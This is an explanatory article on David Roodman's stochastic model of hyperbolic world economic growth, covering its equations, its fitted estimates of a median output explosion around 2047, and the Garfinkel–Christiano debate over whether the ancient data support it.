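# David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory": a random model of accelerating world growth

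## What is hyperbolic growth, and why might an economy follow it?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published on 15 June 2020, David Roodman asked what the growth of the world economy over the past twelve thousand years implies about its future growth. Roodman worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that had to divide its money among causes such as pandemic preparedness and AI safety. The mathematics is in his technical paper of the same date, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

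The usual forecast for this century is modest economic growth. Population growth is slowing, and even the United Nations' high projection puts it at 0.7% a year by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Poorer countries can grow faster, but probably only until they catch up. Roodman derives from these facts a forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He calls this an inside view, meaning a forecast based on the particulars of the present case, and contrasts it with an outside view, which is based on the statistics of past cases. Growth has accelerated markedly at least twice, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and almost no one predicted either.

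Roodman measures the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation to 1990 dollars. He puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is between fifteen and sixteen doublings. At an even pace, each doubling would have taken about 780 years, but the latest took nineteen, from 2000 to 2019.

### The growth equation

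Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If y is the size of an economy and dy/dt its increase per unit of time, then

dy/dt = s·y

and the growth rate is s, however large y becomes. The doubling time never changes. Hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls "superexponential", needs one more parameter:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. When B = 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When B = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. At 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

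For an economy that starts at size y0, the solution is

y(t) = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, the quantity in brackets falls steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, y is infinite, because y is that quantity raised to a negative power. Roodman calls this moment the explosion, and it comes at

t = y0^(−B) / (s·B)

A hyperbolically growing economy would reach infinite size at a finite date because its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Suppose B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The second takes 500, the third 250 and the fourth 125. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times its original size and about 1,998 years have passed. The infinitely many doublings that remain all fit into the next two years or so, since 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … adds up to 2,000. Exponential growth with the same first doubling would take 10,000 years for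 ten doublings.

For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 2^(−B)) times as long as the first. With B = 0.55, that is about 3.15 times as long. The total time is finite for any positive B, though it becomes very long as B approaches zero.

The solution also implies that the growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the explosion. With B = 1, an economy a century away from explosion is growing at 1% a year, and one ten years away at 10%. Hyperbolic growth forms a straight line when the economy's size is plotted against the years remaining, with both axes logarithmic, so researchers who suspect it in historical data look for that line.

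### From population to output

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Mora and Amiot were the first to apply this equation to human history, in a 1960 study of population. In Roodman's account, they reasoned that exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a population, since if two separate groups each grow at 2% a year, so does their total. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy one another's innovations, which speeds it up. If copying has the stronger effect, the growth rate should rise as the population grows. The three fitted the hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

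That day has now passed, and *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the population at around 8.3 billion. The exact date was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The published margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve itself was more serious, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

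The population growth rate had begun to fall long before that. Roodman dates its peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year; Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates it to 1963 and puts the rate below 1% by 2020. According to Cohen, von Foerster's projection failed because it made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. The pattern had held for two millennia but broke within a decade of its publication, which is a reason to doubt later models of the same kind. Roodman grants that the episode should make forecasters humble. He also points out that total output growth has slowed much less than population growth, and he prefers to model GWP because output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate.

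The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The second is that, as Thomas Malthus argued, population expands to the limit that current technology can feed, so the growth rate of population is proportional to the growth rate of technology. Together, these make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Kremer also assembled population estimates from one million BC, when the population was about 125,000 and growing by about 0.0003% a year, to 1990. When he fitted a growth equation to the data up to 1960, he obtained a scale effect of 1.22, with a standard error of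 0.11.

A correlation between two things that both rose over time is weak evidence that one caused the other, so Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. He found that those with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. He also offered an explanation for the recent slowdown in population growth. If population takes time to catch up with rising technology, incomes gradually rise, and if people with high incomes have fewer children, population growth eventually falls.

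The economist Robin Hanson studied world output instead of population. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) covers two million years, using estimates adapted from the economic historian Brad De Long. Hanson described the record as three exponential modes, hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled roughly every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. In his account, growth speeds up mainly in the transitions between modes. Roodman observes that an endless series of ever faster modes would also end in a singularity.

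### Why ideas speed up growth

Kremer's first assumption rests on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. While one farmer is ploughing a field, nobody else can plough it, but any number of farmers can use a better method of ploughing at the same time. Inventing the method also costs the same whether ten people adopt it or ten million.

Doubling the workers, machines and skills in effect creates a second copy of the economy, with twice the output. If the stock of technology also doubles, so that any given inputs yield twice as much, output quadruples.

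Roodman works through an example in which an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each stock. Each stock doubles to 2, and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times the output, the economy can reinvest four times as much, so in the second generation each stock gains four units and reaches 6. Each stock has tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, to 36. In the third generation, each stock gains 36 units and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

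In this example, the growth rate rises only because technology grows. If technology stayed at one unit and everything else proceeded as before, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. Letting technology grow, and smoothing the steps between generations into continuous time, gives the hyperbolic equation with B = 1/2.

### How Solow kept growth steady

Most economists nevertheless learn a model in which growth settles at a constant rate. Robert Solow developed it in the 1950s, when it had become clear that more workers and factories could not account for industrial-era growth. Industrial countries got more value from the same labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870. Economists added technology to their models to explain the difference.

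In the version Roodman describes, some output is reinvested in capital and human capital, both of which wear out. Labour and technology are exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets their growth at a fixed rate, such as 1% a year, and no output is reinvested in them. Doubling the machines without adding workers or improving technology less than doubles output, so as capital accumulates, reinvestment doesn't keep up with wear and tear. Capital's growth then slows to a rate set by the growth of labour and technology.

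This design made sense because it matched the fairly steady growth of output per person in industrial countries and left open the question of what drives invention, which nobody could answer at the time. It also avoided predicting infinite output within a finite time. Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". But the model assumes steady growth, so it can't explain it. The assumption is also odd, because it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, when richer societies spend more on research. In the 1980s and 1990s, Paul Romer and others rebuilt growth theory with technology endogenous, meaning that output and investment inside the model determine it.

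The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible ultimate source of steady economic growth. Roodman finds the proposal sensible but notes that American history does not fit it neatly. U.S. population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed roughly constant.

### When every input is endogenous

Roodman's own multi-factor model gives all the inputs the treatment that Solow reserved for capital. Output depends on technology A, capital K, population P and human capital H:

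Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

The three exponents of 0.3 add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the exponent on natural resources, which Roodman holds fixed in this version. Each of the four inputs grows through reinvested output and shrinks through depreciation, as machines rust, people die, and societies lose some of their knowledge. Technology can also change the return on investment. In his illustrative numbers, better technology slightly lowers the return for population and raises it for human capital, to represent parents having fewer children and educating them longer.

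Such a system almost never grows at a steady positive rate. A version with a single input shows why. An economy of size y grows at the rate s·y^B − d, where s·y^B is the contribution of reinvestment and d is the rate of depreciation. The two terms cancel at only one size. An economy slightly below that size shrinks, which reduces the reinvestment term and makes it shrink faster, until it is decaying at nearly the rate d. An economy slightly above that size grows, which raises the reinvestment term and makes it grow faster, until it explodes.

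Roodman simulated the four-input version twice, starting population at 1 both times and the other inputs at 0.03107 in the first run and 0.03117 in the second. The first economy sank into a poverty trap. The second lost population, barely changed for many centuries, and then took off, exploding around 1800. He chose the starting value to produce that date, so the date isn't evidence for the model. But the second run shows that one unchanging set of equations can produce both a very long stagnation and a sudden takeoff.

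The model is hard to use in practice because the takeoff date depends on starting values that nobody can measure for the Stone Age, and no general formula gives the date. But when one input grows to infinity, the others either do so at the same moment or collapse. The path of each input that grows to infinity comes ever closer to the single-variable equation, and the scale effect is the same for all of them. Partly for this reason, Roodman fits one equation to GWP alone instead of modeling the four inputs.

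### If ideas get harder to find

Inventions may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips at the regular pace of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues attributed continued exponential growth to increases in research effort large enough to offset the decline in productivity.

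Rising costs weaken the feedback from output to technology but don't necessarily stop it. Kremer considered the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so each one is a smaller proportional improvement than the last. The population growth rate then rises roughly with population to the power 2/3, so growth still accelerates. In an endogenous model, research spending grows with the rest of the economy, because a larger economy has more to spend.

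In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. A parameter, φ, describes how existing technology affects further invention. At φ = 0, a dollar of research adds the same amount to technology however advanced technology already is. At −1, each doubling of technology halves what the dollar adds. In his illustrative economy, constant output is unstable as long as φ is above −9, the value at which a doubling of technology cuts the yield of research to 1/512. To estimate φ, Roodman adapted a calculation that Bloom and colleagues had made from aggregate American data for 1930–2015. He measured research effort in terms of consumer prices, rather than skilled workers' wages as they had, because research in his model uses up ordinary output. The result was about −3.

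The margin between −3 and −9 depends on fixed resources' share of production. If that share is r, Roodman's condition puts the threshold at −(1 − r)/r, with his other assumptions unchanged. A share of one tenth gives −9, but a share of one quarter gives −3, which leaves no margin. Kremer, who had very poor economies in mind, regarded one third as a generous estimate of land's share, which would put the threshold at −2. With no fixed resources there is no threshold, and the system is unstable however hard ideas become to find.

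Instability is also an easy condition to meet, because it doesn't require growth to accelerate at any particular speed. Under Roodman's approximate conversion between φ and B for an economy without a fixed resource, a φ of −3 corresponds to a B of about 0.15, so all the doublings together would take ten times as long as the first. His estimate of B from the long historical record, 0.55, converts to a φ of about +0.2, which would mean that ideas had become slightly easier to find.

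## How does Roodman's model work, and what does it predict?

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman built his GWP series by multiplying world population by income per person. His population figures up to 1400 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and those from 1500 to 2010 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. He extended the series to 2019 using population figures from the United Nations and growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

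Maddison also estimated world income per person for 1 CE, for 1000 and for dates from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman used $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With four million people alive, total world income was $1.6 billion. In 2019, 7.6 billion people with an average income of $9,663 produced $73.6 trillion.

Of the 21 dates before 1500 in the series, 18 had no income figure. Roodman filled these gaps by assuming that, between known figures, the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population grew 42-fold while income rose only from $400 to $467, so each doubling of population comes with about 3% more income. Nearly all the ancient growth in the series is therefore population growth. The rule can be wrong over shorter periods. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but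 in Roodman's series world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

De Long, whose estimates Hanson had used, estimated ancient incomes by extrapolating backwards from the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He also added a factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman dropped both steps. The link came from a period when output was growing faster than population, so it is a poor guide to periods when population growth absorbed most gains. Goods also improved before 1800, by an amount Roodman could not measure.

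Roodman extended the series back to one million BCE but prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because population figures for earlier dates are mostly conjecture. The longer series also spans the evolution of language, which he dates to only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before then, he suggests, a technique such as making handaxes may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors. One set of parameters is unlikely to describe growth both before and after such a change.

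Roodman had annual figures for the years since 1950 but kept only one per decade, plus 2019. Output may fluctuate around a trend, with a boom followed by slower growth as the economy returns to normal. In annual data, this would look like high output causing slow growth, which would lower the estimated scale effect. The distortion would affect only high values of GWP, because only the modern part of the series is annual.

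The preferred series has 36 data points, and the 35 steps between them range from nine to 5,000 years. Roodman gave the most ancient observations about a third the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

### Why the shocks must be continuous

In Kremer's regression, the growth rate between two dates depends on population at the first date plus a random error, which stands for everything else that happened in the interval. In a hyperbolic process, those events should also affect later growth within the interval, but the regression leaves this out. If an epidemic destroys a quarter of world output halfway through a decade, for example, a scale effect of 0.55 means that the smaller economy then grows about 15% more slowly than it otherwise would have, and it starts the next decade further behind. A lucky shock has the opposite effect, and a run of early luck can bring the takeoff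 forward by thousands of years.

This makes the regression inconsistent with itself. If the rule holds for five-year steps, applying it twice gives a different range of outcomes from applying it once to a ten-year step, because the first shock changes the growth that follows it. The problem is worse when the steps range from nine to 5,000 years. The inconsistency probably also leads the regression to understate the chance of extreme outcomes.

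Roodman's solution was to let shocks arrive at every instant, so that one rule covers a microsecond and, after enough compounding, a millennium. A process of this kind is called a diffusion. The mathematics is the stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century and which Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton later used to price stock options. Roodman's equation is

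dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and dY is its change over an instant dt.

- s·Y^(1+B) is growth from reinvested output, the same term as in the equation for hyperbolic growth.
- δ·Y is growth or decline at a constant percentage rate. A negative δ represents depreciation.
- dW is the random shock. It is a step in a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to the time elapsed.
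- σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) sets the size of the shocks. The square root is the geometric mean of the two powers of Y in the first bracket.

If σ and δ are both zero, the model reduces to the deterministic hyperbolic equation. Otherwise, each run from the same starting point produces a different history, which Roodman calls a rollout. He plotted twenty rollouts from 10,000 BCE. One exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

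### How a change of variable makes the model usable

To fit the equation to data, Roodman needed to know how probable each observed value of GWP was, given the one before it. Most stochastic equations have no formula for this. His does, because he can replace Y with

X = Y^(−B)

This is the quantity in brackets in the solution of the hyperbolic equation, which falls by s·B a year and reaches zero at the explosion. With noise and depreciation, Itô's rules give

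dX = (−δ·B·X − s·B + ½·σ²·B·(B+1))dt + σ·B·√X·dW

The term ½·σ²·B·(B+1) appears because a fall in output Y raises X by more than an equal rise lowers it. Random shocks therefore push X upwards on average, which delays the explosion.

The mathematician William Feller solved an equation of this form in 1951. It is often called the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process, after John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross, who later brought it into finance, where economists use it to model interest rates. Feller's solution gives the probability distribution of X at any later date, and converting X back into Y gives the distribution of GWP.

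Roodman then used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed series most probable. For each of the 35 steps, he computed the probability density of the later value given the earlier one, and he searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that maximized the product of these densities. He also had to choose whether output stays infinite or immediately becomes finite again when X reaches zero. The version in which it stays infinite fitted better for every series he tried.

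Roodman tested his maximum likelihood method on thousands of artificial histories, generated by his equation with a true B of 0.552. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Kremer's method gave a standard deviation of 0.136 and overestimated B by 0.019 on average. Roodman expected his method to do better because the artificial data met its assumptions exactly, so the test measures how much precision it gains when those assumptions hold.

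The change of variable that gives the model a known solution works only if the size of the shocks depends on Y in exactly the way the equation specifies. B therefore determines both how growth accelerates and how the shocks scale with output, though nothing in economics requires the two to be linked. Roodman acknowledges that this restriction may make the model overstate or understate how random economic history has been.

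### The preferred estimates

In his preferred fit, Roodman estimates B at 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. The estimate of s is 0.000147, so reinvestment would make a world economy of $1 billion grow by about 0.015% a year. The estimate of δ is a decline of about 0.003% a year, but its standard error is almost four times as large, so the true value could well be zero. The estimate of σ is 0.00457.

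At the 2019 level of GWP, these figures imply a typical one-year shock of about 10% of output. In Roodman's annual data, however, growth since 1950 stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Tying the noise to B may partly explain the mismatch.

Roodman tested for exponential growth by setting s to zero, which removes the link between output and the growth rate. The fit became much worse. The test statistic was 61.7, and values above about 3.8 are significant at the usual 5% level. This is strong evidence against a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE. It doesn't settle whether growth has been exponential in the past century, because the test covers the whole period.

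Starting from GWP in 2019, the model predicts a median explosion year of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The probability that output never explodes is only about 10^−69, because a modelled economy can avoid explosion only by shrinking until depreciation outweighs reinvestment. In the preferred fit, the two balance at a GWP of $69 million, roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. World output would have to fall about a millionfold to reach that level. The exact power of ten in the probability means little because the estimate of δ is so imprecise.

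When the model starts in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion date is 1527, with a standard error of 3,263 years. By this estimate, actual history is about five centuries behind the median simulated path, a small gap over twelve thousand years. The probability of no explosion is still only about 1.6 in ten billion, so the model's randomness affects when output explodes but has almost no effect on whether it does. Roodman had hoped to find that infinite output was possible but not inevitable.

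### Working out 2047 by hand

The date follows from a short calculation with Roodman's published estimates. In 2019, GWP was 73,640 in billions of dollars, so

X = 73,640^(−0.552) ≈ 0.00206

Without noise, X falls each year by s·B = 0.000147 × 0.552 ≈ 0.0000811. Depreciation is too small to matter at this level of output. X would therefore reach zero after 0.00206 / 0.0000811 ≈ 25 years, in 2044.

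The noise correction, ½·σ²·B·(B+1), comes to about 0.0000089 a year in the other direction. The net fall is then about 0.0000722 a year, and the wait becomes about 28 years, which gives 2047. (More exactly, the average wait is 28.5 years. The median, from Roodman's formula, is 27.6, because a few late explosions raise the average.)

The wait is short because the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of GWP. Actual growth averaged about 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. The model calculates growth from the level of GWP alone, so a recent slowdown affects the forecast only by leaving GWP lower than it would have been and by slightly changing the estimated parameters.

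The smooth curve that Roodman drew through the historical data reaches infinity in 2047. It puts GWP at $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the 2019 level, and at $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

### How firm is the date?

The standard error of eight years gives a 95% confidence range of 2031 to 2063 for the median explosion year. Even if the fitted parameters were exactly right, individual histories would vary around the median, and Roodman's formula implies that 90% of those starting in 2019 would explode between about 2039 and 2059. To include both kinds of uncertainty in his graphs, he ran 10,000 rollouts, each with parameters drawn at random from the range the data allow.

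Neither calculation includes the possibility that the equation is wrong, and neither does the probability of 10^−69. That figure is the chance of no explosion if the world obeys the equation, and the chance that the equation is wrong is realistically far larger.

The results also depend on which observations Roodman includes. He fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series:

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | Steps | B (standard error) | Median explosion (standard error) |
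|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade, plus 2019 | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade, plus 2019 | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |

Using annual data instead of one observation per decade delays the predicted explosion by 26 years in the shorter series and 19 in the longer one. Both shifts are more than twice the standard error of the ten-year estimate. If the diffusion described the economy exactly, the spacing of the observations would affect the precision of the estimates without pushing them in one direction. Roodman attributes the shifts to short-term fluctuations in the annual data that the model leaves out. That is a reason to prefer the thinner data, but it also suggests that the model is incomplete.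 Roodman describes his preference for the 2047 fit as mild.

A different problem appears when the model is fitted to the million-year series with annual data after 1950. A world that starts in one million BCE then has a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 rollouts took off. Roodman suggests that human survival may really have been improbable, in which case anyone able to study the question must live in one of the rare histories where humans survived. Or the model may be missing something that kept early populations stable, such as the Malthusian adjustment between population and income, which a model with one variable cannot represent. He says the model is surely incomplete.

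An earlier estimate was close to Roodman's. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population, economic and financial series were all compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the two estimates share much of their data. Johansen and Sornette took their long-run output figures from De Long, who had built on Maddison's work.

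### Population and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to three other series, again starting in 10,000 BCE and with one observation per decade after 1950. He considers GWP the most suitable series because societies reinvest output in the things that produce it. Population growth depends on more than the size of the population, and income per person is a ratio, so it can't be invested to produce more of itself.

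For population, the scale effect is 0.558, almost the same as for GWP, as expected given that population growth accounts for most GWP growth before the industrial era. But the median predicted year of explosion is later, 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility.

World income per person gives a scale effect of 1.70 and a median explosion year of 2028. Roodman also used French income per person to represent the most productive economies, because France was close to the most productive in both Roman and modern times and has good records from 1280 on. That series gives a scale effect of 0.95 and a median explosion year of 2065, with a standard error of 43 years.

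Both income fits are poor. Income barely changed for millennia and then rose steeply within a few centuries, and the model can match such a sudden rise only with a very high scale effect. When Roodman ran the two fitted models forward from 10,000 BCE, the median rollout in each reached infinite income before 6600 BCE.

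## Does the historical record support the model?

Roodman ran 10,000 rollouts from 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This test is easier to pass than it looks because he had already fitted the parameters to the whole series. The simulated takeoffs are also spread over thousands of years, so actual history could have gone quite differently and still fallen near the middle of the distribution.

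### Refitting the model at each date

Roodman also ran a harder test, predicting each value of GWP from earlier data alone. For 1820, he fitted the model to figures up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, fell at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated the test for fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019. For dates before about 1500, the fitting procedure often had too little earlier data to produce an estimate.

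If the model were right, the fourteen rankings would spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high ranking at one date wouldn't make a high one more likely at the next. But GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 ranked above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 all ranked low. With random rankings, three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur in only about 1% of such tests.

Roodman also tested the preferred fit formally. The rankings of all 35 steps passed a test for even spread (p = 0.49), though he notes that this may be only because there are so few of them. They failed a test for independence (p = 0.007), meaning that a correlation this strong would appear about seven times in a thousand if the errors were unrelated. With annual data after 1950, the model failed both tests.

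The industrial revolution was probably more than a random fluctuation around a hyperbolic trend. Growth sped up by more than the earlier record implied, and the 1870 value was still high relative to the model's predictions even though that fit included 1820. More recently, growth has been slower than the model predicted. A burst followed by a levelling-off would be consistent with a single transition from slow growth to fast. The test cannot assess the agricultural revolution, because the series begins at about the same time as farming.

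### How good are the early figures?

In September 2020, three months after Roodman's report, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long critique of the idea that growth has been hyperbolic since the Stone Age. He tested the version he found in Kremer's work, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little evidence for it.

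His first objection is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The objection also applies to Roodman, who used the same atlas as Kremer for this period. Roodman points out that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but he also says that their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

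Some estimates differ by much more. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* (2025) describes population growth as roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and faster than exponential afterwards. At its fitted rate for the first period, population grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 2,800 years, or about twelvefold over the 7,000 years. In Roodman's series, population grows only three and a half times over the same period, from 4 million to 14 million.

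Whether the record shows acceleration can depend on a single estimate, such as the population in 1 CE. In Roodman's series, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and about every 1,090 years between 1 CE and 1500, a clear acceleration. If the true population in 1 CE were one and a half times his figure of 168 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 1,880 years, and the acceleration would disappear. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman's own source on uncertainty gives for that date.

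Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that he believed economists had not yet analysed. Some of it came from radiocarbon dating, where researchers use the number of dated remains from a period as an indicator of population size. These population estimates often show isolated bursts of growth at different times in different regions, which archaeologists typically link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel considered this weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

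The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the most detailed reply, doubted that radiocarbon counts can track population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also suspected that archaeologists had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where growth sped up. Garfinkel acknowledged that this was possible, and estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for settling the question.

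### Is there acceleration before 1700?

Garfinkel ran a regression on population estimates up to 1700, modelling the growth rate as a·P^b, where P is population and b plays the same role as Roodman's B. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both exponential growth (b = 0) and fairly strong acceleration. The top of the interval is close to 0.558, Roodman's estimate for population over the whole period to 2019. The data before 1700 therefore do not establish whether the growth rate rose with population, and much of the apparent precision of Roodman's estimate probably comes from the last three centuries.

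Christiano thought a simpler comparison was more informative. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have been slower before 1 CE. But he noted that if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. He accepted that data for 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to count as evidence of acceleration.

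Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Any B above zero leads to an explosion, so rejecting B = 1 counts against Kremer's estimate but does not rule out Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The reply is correct, but Garfinkel's interval also includes zero, so his regression doesn't support B > 0 either.

### What Roodman's checks on the data cover

Roodman tested how much errors in the early figures might affect his results. He scaled the series down in one run and up in another, using a published measure of uncertainty that falls from 1 for the oldest observations to 0.01 for the newest. The oldest values changed by a factor of about 2.7 and the newest hardly at all. Scaling down lowered B to 0.492 and moved the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050. Scaling up raised B to 0.616 and moved the median year to 2043.

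He also replaced his series with De Long's. That series ends in 2000, so he cut his own off there for comparison. B fell from 0.595 to 0.517, and the median explosion year moved from 2031 to 2022, which has now passed.

The scaling test covers only errors that make the early figures all too high or all too low. It doesn't cover a mistake at a single date, such as the one in the example for 1 CE, or separate mistakes in different directions. It also can't detect circularity. Christiano notes that scholars often filled gaps in the ancient record using their own ideas of how populations grow. If they assumed gradual acceleration, a model of gradual acceleration will fit their figures well, however large the allowance for error.

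The date of the explosion is robust to these changes because it depends mainly on modern data, which makes the robustness less encouraging. Today's output is well known, and the fitted growth rate at that level can't differ too much from recent growth rates. Better Stone Age figures would do more to settle whether growth was already accelerating then than to change the date.

### A curve or a series of steps?

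Roodman's statistical test compared hyperbolic growth with a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE. Garfinkel considered a different alternative, in which growth was slow before the industrial revolution, rose over a few centuries and then stopped rising. Roodman didn't include this alternative, so his test can't reject it.

Garfinkel finds a one-off transition plausible because farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, goods and news moved no faster than wind or horses could carry them, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. He cites economic historian Robert Allen's account of England as an example of how several of these conditions could have changed together. Expanding trade raised English wages, which gave people a reason to invent labour-saving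 machines, and cheap coal made those machines economical to run. The resulting growth then funded more research.

Christiano objected that a long list of differences is a reason to expect gradual change unless something makes them all change at once. Garfinkel answered that they did all change within a few centuries, even if no one can fully explain why, and that they probably influenced one another. Christiano was more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp break at the start of farming. If people both forage and farm, and only the farmed food is increasing, growth in total food will jump once farming supplies a large share of it.

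The two also disagreed about the period since 1500, for which the data are better. Christiano argued that growth clearly accelerated throughout this period, and that a model with three constant growth rates, for foraging, farming and industry, fits it terribly. Roodman's figures do show a gradual rise, with GWP growing by about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over several centuries and many countries would look gradual too. Part of the early rise may also have been a one-off effect of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which let the Old World feed more people. The evidence on this point doesn't favour either side much.

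Christiano also argued that a model of three exponentials needs more parameters than Roodman's four, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how the rival model is specified. A random model of growth phases could need only five parameters: one for how long phases last, two for how much faster each phase is than the last, one for the size of yearly fluctuations and one for the smoothness of transitions.

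Roodman complained that nobody had specified such a model in enough detail to test it. If every gap between a curve and the data can be called "error", any curve will fit, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A proper model must also state how the errors behave. Usually they should be independent, so a curve that stays below the data for decades is probably the wrong shape. This is a fair demand, but Roodman's own model fails the same check because its errors are correlated.

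By the end, their positions were closer than their arguments suggest. Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all over. He also doubted that sophisticated mathematics could add much to a verbal debate when the data were so poor. Garfinkel considered a one-off transition and noisy hyperbolic growth about equally plausible. Christiano did not trust the dates and probabilities from Roodman's model, because its random shocks leave out real connections between events. He concluded from history alone only that another acceleration might or might not come soon, but he thought this was an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

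### Would steps rule out another acceleration?

Even if growth comes in steps, another step may follow. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, raises this possibility in *a note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, and cites Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore it. Hanson estimated how much faster each growth mode was than the one before and how long each lasted, then assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones. On that assumption, the world economy could enter a new mode within the next century, with output doubling in days or weeks.

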